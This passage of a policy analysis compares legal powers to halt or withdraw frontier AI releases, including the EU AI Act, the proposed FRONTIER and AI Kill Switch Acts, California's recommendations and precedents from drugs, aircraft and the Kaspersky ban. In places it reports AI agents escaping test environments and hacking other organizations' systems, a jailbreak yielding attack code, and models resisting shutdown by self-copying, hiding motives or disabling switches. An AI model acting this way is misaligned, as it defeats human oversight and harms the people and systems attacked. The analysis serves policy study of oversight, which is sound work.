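| New is-informed letter | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; no breach needed | Same day | Bars unlicensed exports, and foreign use if that counts as an export; little effect on published weights | Limited to excess of power and constitutional claims |
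| Export penalties and denial orders | Violation of an export order, license or regulation; temporary orders for imminent violations | Temporary orders quickly, fines only after notice and a chance for a hearing | Can bar all of a company's exports | Formal hearing before civil penalties; criminal trial |
| FTC action | Deceptive or unfair treatment of customers | Usually many months | Usually changes claims or practices; deletion of a model is rare | Ordinary court review |
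| Lost contracts | An agency's choice of supplier | Depends on the contract | None directly | Agencies have wide freedom to choose |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | A finding that the supplier threatens national security | Days | None directly | One ruling for Anthropic, one against; rehearing request pending in mid-November |
| Defense Production Act | A national defense need | Potentially fast | Might compel supply or information; no clear power to stop a release | Untested for withdrawing an AI model |
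| State lawsuit | Violation of state law | Months or years, unless a judge grants an early injunction | A judge could restrict a model | Ordinary trial and appeal |
| Informal request | None | Hours | Whatever the company accepts | Possible First Amendment claim if officials use threats to suppress speech |

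## Laws and proposals that let a regulator stop a release

American officials have no law written for stopping a release, so they have to use export, consumer or procurement law. The European Union does have such a law, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission require a developer to take a general-purpose AI model off the European market, even if the developer has never made an agreement with any government. Bills in Congress, a set of recommendations in California, and proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI would create similar powers in the United States, but none had become law by early December 2026.

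### From questions to a recall in the EU

Developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model in Europe, but the Commission can act against the model afterward. Its power to demand changes or a recall dates from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can take four steps:

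1. Ask the developer for documents and information. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
2. Evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that officials can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code.
3. Call for corrective measures, such as better safeguards.
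4. Call on the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The last two steps have different thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials can call for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that the most capable models pose to the EU as a whole. For restriction, withdrawal and recall, the article requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". On the wording alone, the Commission could have a model withdrawn without evaluating it first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls these measures the most extreme case, and an EU court would expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not have worked.

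The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one can face a fine. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a company whose turnover is above €500 million. The same maximum applies if a developer withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses evaluators access to a model.

A withdrawal under the Act would cover only the EU market. The developer could keep serving Americans if it blocked European users by location, which is much easier than checking their nationality.

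### How the Commission can make a promise binding

Before it requests measures, the AI Office can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission does not have to prove a violation to do this.

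If Anthropic had promised the Commission that it would report serious misuse of Fable 5 within 48 hours, the Commission could have put that deadline in its decision, and Anthropic would then have had a legal duty to meet it. Anthropic's June 2026 promises to Commerce, in Commerce's June 30 letter, were vaguer and probably created no such duty.

Lawfare compares the procedure with EU competition law, where companies have long settled cases this way. In 2009, Microsoft promised to offer European users of Windows a choice of web browsers, and the Commission made the promise binding. Microsoft then left the choice screen out of a Windows update, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million.

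The comparison may not hold for fines. The EU's competition rules expressly provide for fines when a company breaks a binding commitment. Article 101 of the AI Act lists failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93" among the grounds for fines, and a company could argue that it offered its commitment without a request from the Commission. The Commission would probably reply that breaking a binding decision violates the Act itself. If that argument failed, the Commission could still reopen the matter and formally request the same measure. Article 93 also limits binding commitments to reducing systemic risks, so a promise to fund joint research would probably not qualify.

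Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code describes one way to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes, and signatories can cite it as evidence of compliance. The safety chapter commits companies to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company applies its own criteria for what is acceptable.

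Breaking the code is not in itself an offense, so the Commission would have to show that the company had also violated the Act. It does take promises under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that left the code would have to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission could still evaluate its models and have them withdrawn. When an American testing agreement ends, the company has no comparable duties.

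### The planned investigations and the research exemption

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to a Euronews report cited by The Next Web.

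Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, so on this view the Act gives the Commission no authority over the escapes.

The Commission has at least two possible answers. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a working company is operating outside the laboratory. But the Act seems to define such testing as trials that a developer arranges deliberately, so an escape fits the definition poorly. The better answer is that the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. That duty applies once a model is on the market.

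The outcome may therefore depend on when a model was released. The exemption would be hard to invoke for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on sale in Europe when it broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI would have a much better argument about a research model it had never released. If the companies win on this point, the Commission could still withdraw released models but would have little power over what happens before a launch.

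### State laws and China's filing rule

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

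Because developers must follow their frameworks, the law can make a voluntary practice enforceable. If a developer's framework promises outside testing before every major release and the company skips the tests, the attorney general can sue. But the company can revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company of Anthropic's size.

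New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

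Neither law lets officials halt a release. A state that wanted to stop one would have to sue, as California has sued OpenAI, and persuade a judge.

China can stop a generative AI service before it launches. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the service and can block the launch by not accepting the filing. The review focuses on the model's outputs, including those about politics. If a provider later breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The rules exempt companies that don't serve the public in mainland China, so as written they would not stop a company from publishing a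 model's weights for users abroad.

### The FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. Most of the bill concerns safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed outside verifiers, but Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

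The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The risk must also be present or impending.

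The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary could continue the restriction only by making a full written finding and issuing a final order, which would expire after 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

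A developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to share the evidence behind the order and show that the evidence was adequate. Every order would have to state what would end it, which Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic apparently did not. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

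On the public evidence, Commerce would have struggled to justify the Fable 5 shutdown under this standard, because it would have had to connect a jailbreak that produced one piece of attack code with an impending disaster on the scale of $1 billion. Officials might have argued that the same technique could unlock far more.

Under the bill, any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents this as a limit on every part of the government. However, a future Secretary could send another export letter citing the reason Lutnick gave in June, diversion to foreign military intelligence, and argue that section 8 did not apply. The developer could sue, but it would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the letter.

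An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained substantially on the restricted model's answers. This would prevent a developer from evading a suspension by using distillation to build a near-copy under another name. It would do little to stop a foreign laboratory from doing the same.

The power would apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it, so if a developer found a way to train a dangerous model with fewer operations, the law would not cover that model.

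Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19. The revision would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version would have blocked states from imposing new duties on developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

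Neither account mentions a change to the emergency power, but the full text of the revision had not appeared by late November, so its terms may still change. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced, but Democrats will then control both houses.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

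The same day, Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a shorter bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use that ability.

The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds don't require that harm, and include a system sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitors or escaping control. The Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the response would have to be proportionate.

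This trigger requires harm that has already happened, unlike the FRONTIER Act's, which covers future harm. A jailbreak that nobody had yet used to do harm would not count, so Homeland Security could not have ordered Fable 5 offline in June. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, an argument similar to the one lawyers are having about the EU's research exemption. The government would answer that the test stopped being structured once the models broke out of it.

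A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not limit how long an order lasts or describe when the Secretary must lift it. A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $20 million per day.

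As introduced, the bill would cover companies that offer an AI system through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only published its model's weights would not be covered, though the Secretary could change the definition by rule.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to resist being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. A legal duty to maintain a switch doesn't guarantee that it will work on such a model, but it would give companies a reason to test theirs before an emergency.

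### California's recommendations

California Governor Gavin Newsom released a report on November 18 that recommends mandatory safety standards and a state power to shut down models. He had commissioned it in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The recommendations are not binding, and the state would need legislation to act on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

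According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order an immediate halt if they had "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could immediately ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

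CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system itself. If the legislature writes that condition into law, a company's refusal would have legal significance that it lacked in June.

Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably let a state give a regulator the power to stop a release. The bill's ban on other emergency restrictions binds only federal officials, and its limits on state law concern disclosure, audits and reporting. The bill would have been more likely to override California's recommended testing standards.

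### What the companies propose

Anthropic and OpenAI sent California different proposals in October for stopping dangerous AI. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares them.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the state attorney general could ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's release, its use inside the company or its further development if an independent assessment confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. Leaving the decision to a judge would protect a developer from a hasty or hostile official better than the other proposals would, but it would also be slower. Although judges can issue emergency orders within a day or so, the independent assessment has to come first, and assessors might need weeks with an unfamiliar model.

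OpenAI proposes requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It objects to the word "switch" because no single mechanism works for every system. An operator might need to stop a training run, isolate one agent, cut off its internet access or suspend the whole service. OpenAI would divide the duty among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that use a model, according to what each controls.

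OpenAI's description is more realistic about the engineering, but it lets the company make the first decision. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in iXBT that independent overseers should examine a developer's failure to act as well as the measures it takes. Without such oversight, a company that thought a threat was minor could lawfully do nothing until someone proved it wrong.

In a November essay, Dario Amodei went further than his company's California proposal. He called for a federal law under which government agencies or licensed independent organizations would test models for biological, cyber and other dangers, and a regulator could block the release of any that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also proposed that companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next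 one, and that the regulator be able to extend the wait. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must show | How long it lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing within the department; courts after a final order |
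| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No limit | Request to reconsider within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Until the danger has passed | Court review, with a possible temporary injunction |
| Anthropic's proposal to California | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Independently confirmed risk of catastrophic harm | Temporary; no period reported | Presumably the ordinary courts |
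| OpenAI's proposal to California | The company operating the system | A threat has arisen | No period reported | None needed for the company's own decision |
| Amodei's federal proposal | A federal regulator | Tests show that the model is too dangerous | No period reported | None reported |

None of these proposals would let an official stop a model merely because its developer had left a testing agreement. The FRONTIER Act would make leaving matter less, because the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier regardless of any agreement with the government. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary.

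### Political abuse, delay and the advantage of large firms

An official with the power to stop dangerous models might also use it against a developer that has offended the president. State officials could misuse such a power too. CalMatters notes that California Governor Gavin Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and a governor with national ambitions might gain from a public fight with an unpopular AI company.

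Supporters of legislation reply that officials can already stop a release, with fewer limits than a new law would set. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the government is relying on powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, and that Congress should fix this as soon as possible. The FRONTIER Act would require a hearing and a statement of evidence, neither of which Anthropic got in June.

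But the bill's protections are weakest at the beginning, when a shutdown does the most harm. No court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. A developer that claimed retaliation might not qualify for that exception, though judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims. If a developer applied for a hearing on the first day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the provisional order could last 37 days, twice as long as the Fable 5 shutdown. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days but would not have to publish the order. California's version protects developers better at this stage because they could go to court immediately.

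The objection about delay, which OpenAI raised over GPT-5.6, applies mainly to proposals that require review before release. An emergency power delays a release only if an official uses it. Amodei's system and the MONITOR Act's approval requirement could delay every major release. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and pause work on systems above 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal review process exists, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

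Others worry that emergency powers come too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This objection is especially strong for published weights, because officials would have to find an imminent danger before anyone had used the model.

Critics also say that leading companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the argument over AI rules is public and many voters distrust the industry. His reply addresses how the rules are made, but even rules written in public can cost a small company proportionally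 more.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce the burden on smaller developers by exempting them from some requirements. Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need annual audits. They would also have to hire a licensed verifier once those figures reached $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. Smaller developers of frontier models would still have to publish reports and could still receive an emergency order, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Amodei's proposed wait would probably burden the leading companies most, because only a company with a much stronger new model would have to postpone using it.

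## How release and withdrawal work for drugs, aircraft and ordinary software

US regulators already withdraw drugs, ground aircraft and recall cars, under laws that define when they may act and what they owe the company. Drug and aircraft makers need permission before they can sell, which regulators can revoke. Makers of cars, toasters and software mostly don't need permission, so the government needs a separate power to force their products off the market. The same was true of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

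### Drugs approved on a promise of further trials

A company normally has to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug helps patients before selling it. For serious diseases, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* allows accelerated approval on earlier evidence. The drug must affect something, such as the growth of a tumor, that is "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit. After approval, the company generally has to run another trial to find out whether patients live longer or suffer less.

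This promise is much more specific than those in the AI agreements. The FDA must set conditions for the trial by the day of approval, and these may include the trial's design, the number of patients and a completion date. It can also require the company to start the trial before approval. Companies report progress about every 180 days, according to the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*.

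The FDA may withdraw the approval on any of four grounds:

- The company does not carry out the trial with due diligence.
- The trial fails to confirm the benefit.
- Other evidence demonstrates that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective.
- The company spreads false or misleading promotional material.

Under the first ground, a broken promise is enough to end lawful sales, even if nobody has found a new problem with the drug. No published American agreement on frontier models works this way. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* covers 1992 to 2025 and reports that later trials confirmed 60% of accelerated approvals, 26% were still awaiting results, and 14% had ended in withdrawal.

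#### Makena

The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. In the main trial, women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial had not shown that their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one. The second trial had nearly four times as many patients and found no significant effect on the babies' health or on births before 35 weeks (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*).

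On October 5, 2020, the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena. The manufacturer requested a hearing nine days later, but the FDA did not grant it until August 2021, and the two sides then spent more than a year preparing. At the hearing in October 2022, Covis Pharma, which had since acquired the drug, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit. The company argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and that Makena should stay on sale for a higher-risk group while Covis studied it further. The FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market in the meantime.

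The commissioner and the chief scientist withdrew Makena's approval on April 6, 2023, two and a half years after the proposal. The decision also covered eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). The FDA announced that, from that day, nobody could lawfully distribute Makena across state lines. The agency did not take back what pharmacies and doctors already had, and its *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* acknowledges that some doctors might use up the remaining supply.

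A drug's manufacturer has to justify keeping its approval, so the FDA didn't have to prove that Makena doesn't work. One adviser, Dr. Ellenberg, said that the evidence was "back to square zero", which is reason enough to withdraw a drug's approval. An American AI developer has no such approval to justify, so an official who wants to restrict its model has to justify the restriction.

#### The faster procedure of 2022

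In December 2022, Congress replaced the hearing with a shorter procedure, though not for cases already under way, such as Makena's. The FDA must give the company notice and an explanation, invite public comment, and offer a meeting and a written appeal. The commissioner can hear the appeal or appoint someone who neither worked on the proposed withdrawal nor reports to an official who did, other than the commissioner. The company can also request a meeting of outside advisers if such advisers haven't already considered the issue.

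The first drug to go through this procedure was Pepaxto, a treatment for blood cancer. Its second trial had missed its main goal and suggested that patients taking the drug died sooner. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, count 231 days from the FDA's notice in July 2023 to its final decision. They think the case might have taken longer if advisers hadn't already met. According to the FDA's draft guidance, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), 30 days should generally be enough for a company to appeal. Clinical Leader (2026) reports that the FDA had not published a final version by May 2026.

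Seven months is still far too slow for a model that someone might be using to attack a power grid. Drug law has a separate emergency power that lets the health secretary suspend an approval immediately if a drug is an imminent hazard to public health. The company gets its hearing afterward. A secretary used this power in 1977 to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug.

Companies usually withdraw a drug before the FDA forces them to. Fortune (2023) called Makena the first drug with this kind of approval to be forcibly removed, because earlier manufacturers had complied once the FDA made its intentions clear. Tobolowsky and Butler count Avastin in 2011 as the first. The two accounts probably differ because Avastin lost its approval only for breast cancer and stayed on sale for other cancers. Companies take the FDA's requests seriously because they know it can force a withdrawal if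 they refuse. By contrast, no court had tested officials' legal power over a hosted model when Anthropic had to decide how to answer them on June 12.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

An aircraft needs two permissions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate establishes that the design meets the safety requirements, and an airworthiness certificate lets an individual plane fly, as GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* explains. The manufacturer must build to the approved design and get separate approval for a major change, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*.

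The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate if it finds, after an investigation, that safety and the public interest require doing so, under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates*. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA. The board has 60 days to decide, and the case can then go to court.

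When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it used an emergency power instead. Two of the planes had crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. More than 40 countries had already acted, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. On March 12, 2019, the FAA's acting head said the agency had no basis for grounding the plane. President Trump called for a grounding the next day, and the FAA issued the order, as The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recounts. The FAA said new evidence from the wreckage had changed its view. That may be true, but the timing suggests that even a specialist regulator with clear powers can feel political pressure.

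The order took effect immediately, though planes in the air could finish their flights. The FAA prohibited airlines from flying the plane but left the type certificate, its approval of the design, in place. Commerce's June 12 letter had a similar legal form, since it left Anthropic's launch valid but made it unlawful to serve foreigners without a license.

The two orders differed much more in what the government explained. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) gives the legal basis, describes the evidence linking the crashes, lists the penalties, and states how anyone with a substantial interest can challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The law also requires the FAA to begin a proceeding on the emergency immediately after issuing such an order.

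That proceeding took 20 months. The FAA identified the unsafe condition, proposed repairs in August 2020 and considered public comments. It approved Boeing's amended design on November 17 and lifted the order the next day, according to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). Airlines still had to repair each plane and retrain pilots before it could carry passengers.

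Acting first and explaining the details later is an established practice among officials, so Commerce could have defended its speed in June by pointing to the FAA. Its silence afterward would have been harder to defend. Anthropic's shutdown was far shorter than Boeing's, but Commerce published neither its evidence nor a fix that would end the restriction.

### Cars and consumer products

Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and most household products go on sale without any approval. The main duties begin after the sale. A carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it must normally fix the cars for free. A company that learns of a substantial hazard in a household product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours.

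Companies agree to nearly all recalls, sometimes after an argument. In April 2021, the CPSC publicly warned families to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after a child died. Peloton called the warning misleading, but it agreed to a recall less than three weeks later.

If a company keeps refusing, both agencies can order a recall, but neither can do it quickly. NHTSA has to make an initial decision and hear the company's response before it issues an order. The CPSC has to bring a case before an administrative judge, though for an imminent hazard it can ask a federal judge to act sooner. The company can contest either agency's order in court. In 2023, NHTSA asked ARC Automotive to recall about 67 million airbag inflators, some of which had exploded and thrown metal fragments at people. ARC refused, and NHTSA had still not issued a final order by the end of 2024.

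A recall can fix a product while its owner keeps it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it repaired them mainly by sending new software over the internet. Anthropic did something similar when it trained a new classifier for Fable 5. A government with a similar recall power over hosted models could order a repair by a certain date and leave the model running, if the danger could wait that long.

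### Ordinary software and the Kaspersky ban

In the United States, software that isn't part of a regulated product, such as a car or a medical device, needs no approval, and no agency has a general power to recall it. The Federal Trade Commission can bind a company through a consent order, usually after deceptive conduct. The European Union, by contrast, has recall powers written for AI models.

The nearest American precedent for the June shutdown is the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* calls it the first action of its kind. The bureau (BIS) also runs export controls, but it issued the ban under a different legal power, a 2019 executive order that lets Commerce prohibit transactions in technology from suppliers under a foreign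 adversary's control or jurisdiction. That power would not cover an American developer like Anthropic, though it might cover a Chinese one like DeepSeek.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) records a process of nearly three years:

1. In August 2021, the Justice Department asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's sales.
2. In May 2022, Commerce demanded documents from the company. It met Kaspersky twice in the following months.
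3. On October 5, 2023, after consulting other agencies, Commerce sent Kaspersky a proposed ban with its reasons.
4. In January 2024, Kaspersky replied in writing and offered changes to its staffing and technical safeguards.
5. On June 20, 2024, Commerce announced the ban. New sales had to stop on July 20, and updates for existing customers on September 29.

Customers therefore had 101 days to find another product. Kaspersky said it would begin closing its American business on July 20, according to International Trade Insights (2024).

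Commerce based the ban on its findings that Russia could compel Kaspersky to help its intelligence services, and that antivirus software has access to everything on a computer. It did not rely on a broken promise or on proof that Kaspersky had spied on its American customers. Kaspersky pointed to internal rules that limited what its staff in Russia could see, but Commerce gave these little weight, partly because the company's leaders could change them "at will". An AI developer's safety framework has the same weakness, since the developer's leaders can change it too.

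The ban applied to Kaspersky and to companies that resold its software or built it into their own products. Copies already on people's computers could keep running, but antivirus software without updates soon misses new threats. Published model weights don't depend on the developer's updates in this way, so a similar ban would have much less effect on a model that people had already downloaded.

Kaspersky had more than eight months between the proposed ban and the final one, whereas Anthropic had about four hours between the first phone call and the letter. Some of this difference is reasonable, because officials had worried about Kaspersky for years, while in June 2026 they believed a newly discovered technique could give foreign attackers dangerous help immediately. That urgency explains why Commerce didn't consult Anthropic before acting, but Commerce could still have sent the company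 its evidence in the following days and invited a written reply, as it had with Kaspersky.

### The systems compared

| Product | Who permits release | Promises or duties | What triggers withdrawal | Notice | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with accelerated approval | FDA | Complete a further trial | Failed or neglected trial, drug not shown to be safe or effective, misleading promotion | Written reasons, then generally about 30 days to appeal | FDA commissioner or an uninvolved official, then the courts |
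| Aircraft | FAA | Build to the approved design | Unsafe condition or emergency | None in an emergency | Independent safety board for certificates, federal appeals court for emergency orders |
| Car or household product | The company | Meet any standards that apply and report defects | Safety defect or failure to meet a standard | Talks first, then a chance to respond before an order | Courts |
| Kaspersky software | The company | None | Unacceptable security risk from a supplier under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction | About 3 months to respond to the proposed ban; after the final one, 30 days for new sales and 101 for updates | Courts |
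| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Voluntary testing, with no published duty to withdraw a model | Commerce's finding that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models | A phone call about 4 hours before the letter | Courts, but only on whether Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |

### Where the comparisons fail

A drug or aircraft approval applies to a fixed product. The drug Makena had the same formula in 2023 as in 2011, and Boeing can't alter a flight control system without FAA approval. But developers constantly adjust a hosted model's safeguards, sometimes in response to a jailbreak found that day. Under aircraft rules, Anthropic might have needed approval for Fable 5's new classifier, and users would have had the weaker version until the approval arrived.

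A regulator can partly solve this problem by approving a plan for future changes to a product. The FDA has been able to do this for medical devices since December 2022, and the manufacturer then doesn't need a new approval for each change within the plan. An AI regulator could similarly approve the tests that each of a developer's new safeguards must pass. This would work less well for a new model with abilities that nobody had foreseen.

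The danger of a frontier model also depends heavily on who uses it. Makena's trials measured what happened to ordinary patients who took the drug as directed. Fable 5 was harmless for nearly everyone, but officials worried that a few users might get past its safeguards to attack someone else. An average over thousands of users is a poor measure of that risk, because one capable attacker could do most of the damage.

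Drug regulators sometimes act on misuse. In June 2017, the FDA asked Endo Pharmaceuticals to stop selling Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, because people were dissolving and injecting it. Endo agreed the following month. The FDA had data on how people were abusing the drug and knew of an HIV outbreak among people who injected it. By contrast, nobody has published evidence that an attacker used the technique Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. If officials had waited for such evidence, they might have learned of the danger from a successful attack.

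Officials and developers also lack an agreed test of whether a model is safe enough. The FDA decided in advance what Makena's second trial should measure, and when the results came in, even Covis accepted that they did not confirm a benefit. The two sides could then argue about what to do, whereas Anthropic and the government had no agreed test to start from in June 2026.

An agreed test would not guarantee that a released product is safe, since the 737 MAX had passed the FAA's certification before either crash. A government can also explain a withdrawal without such a test. The FAA published its reasons the same day it grounded the MAX, before it knew why the planes had crashed.
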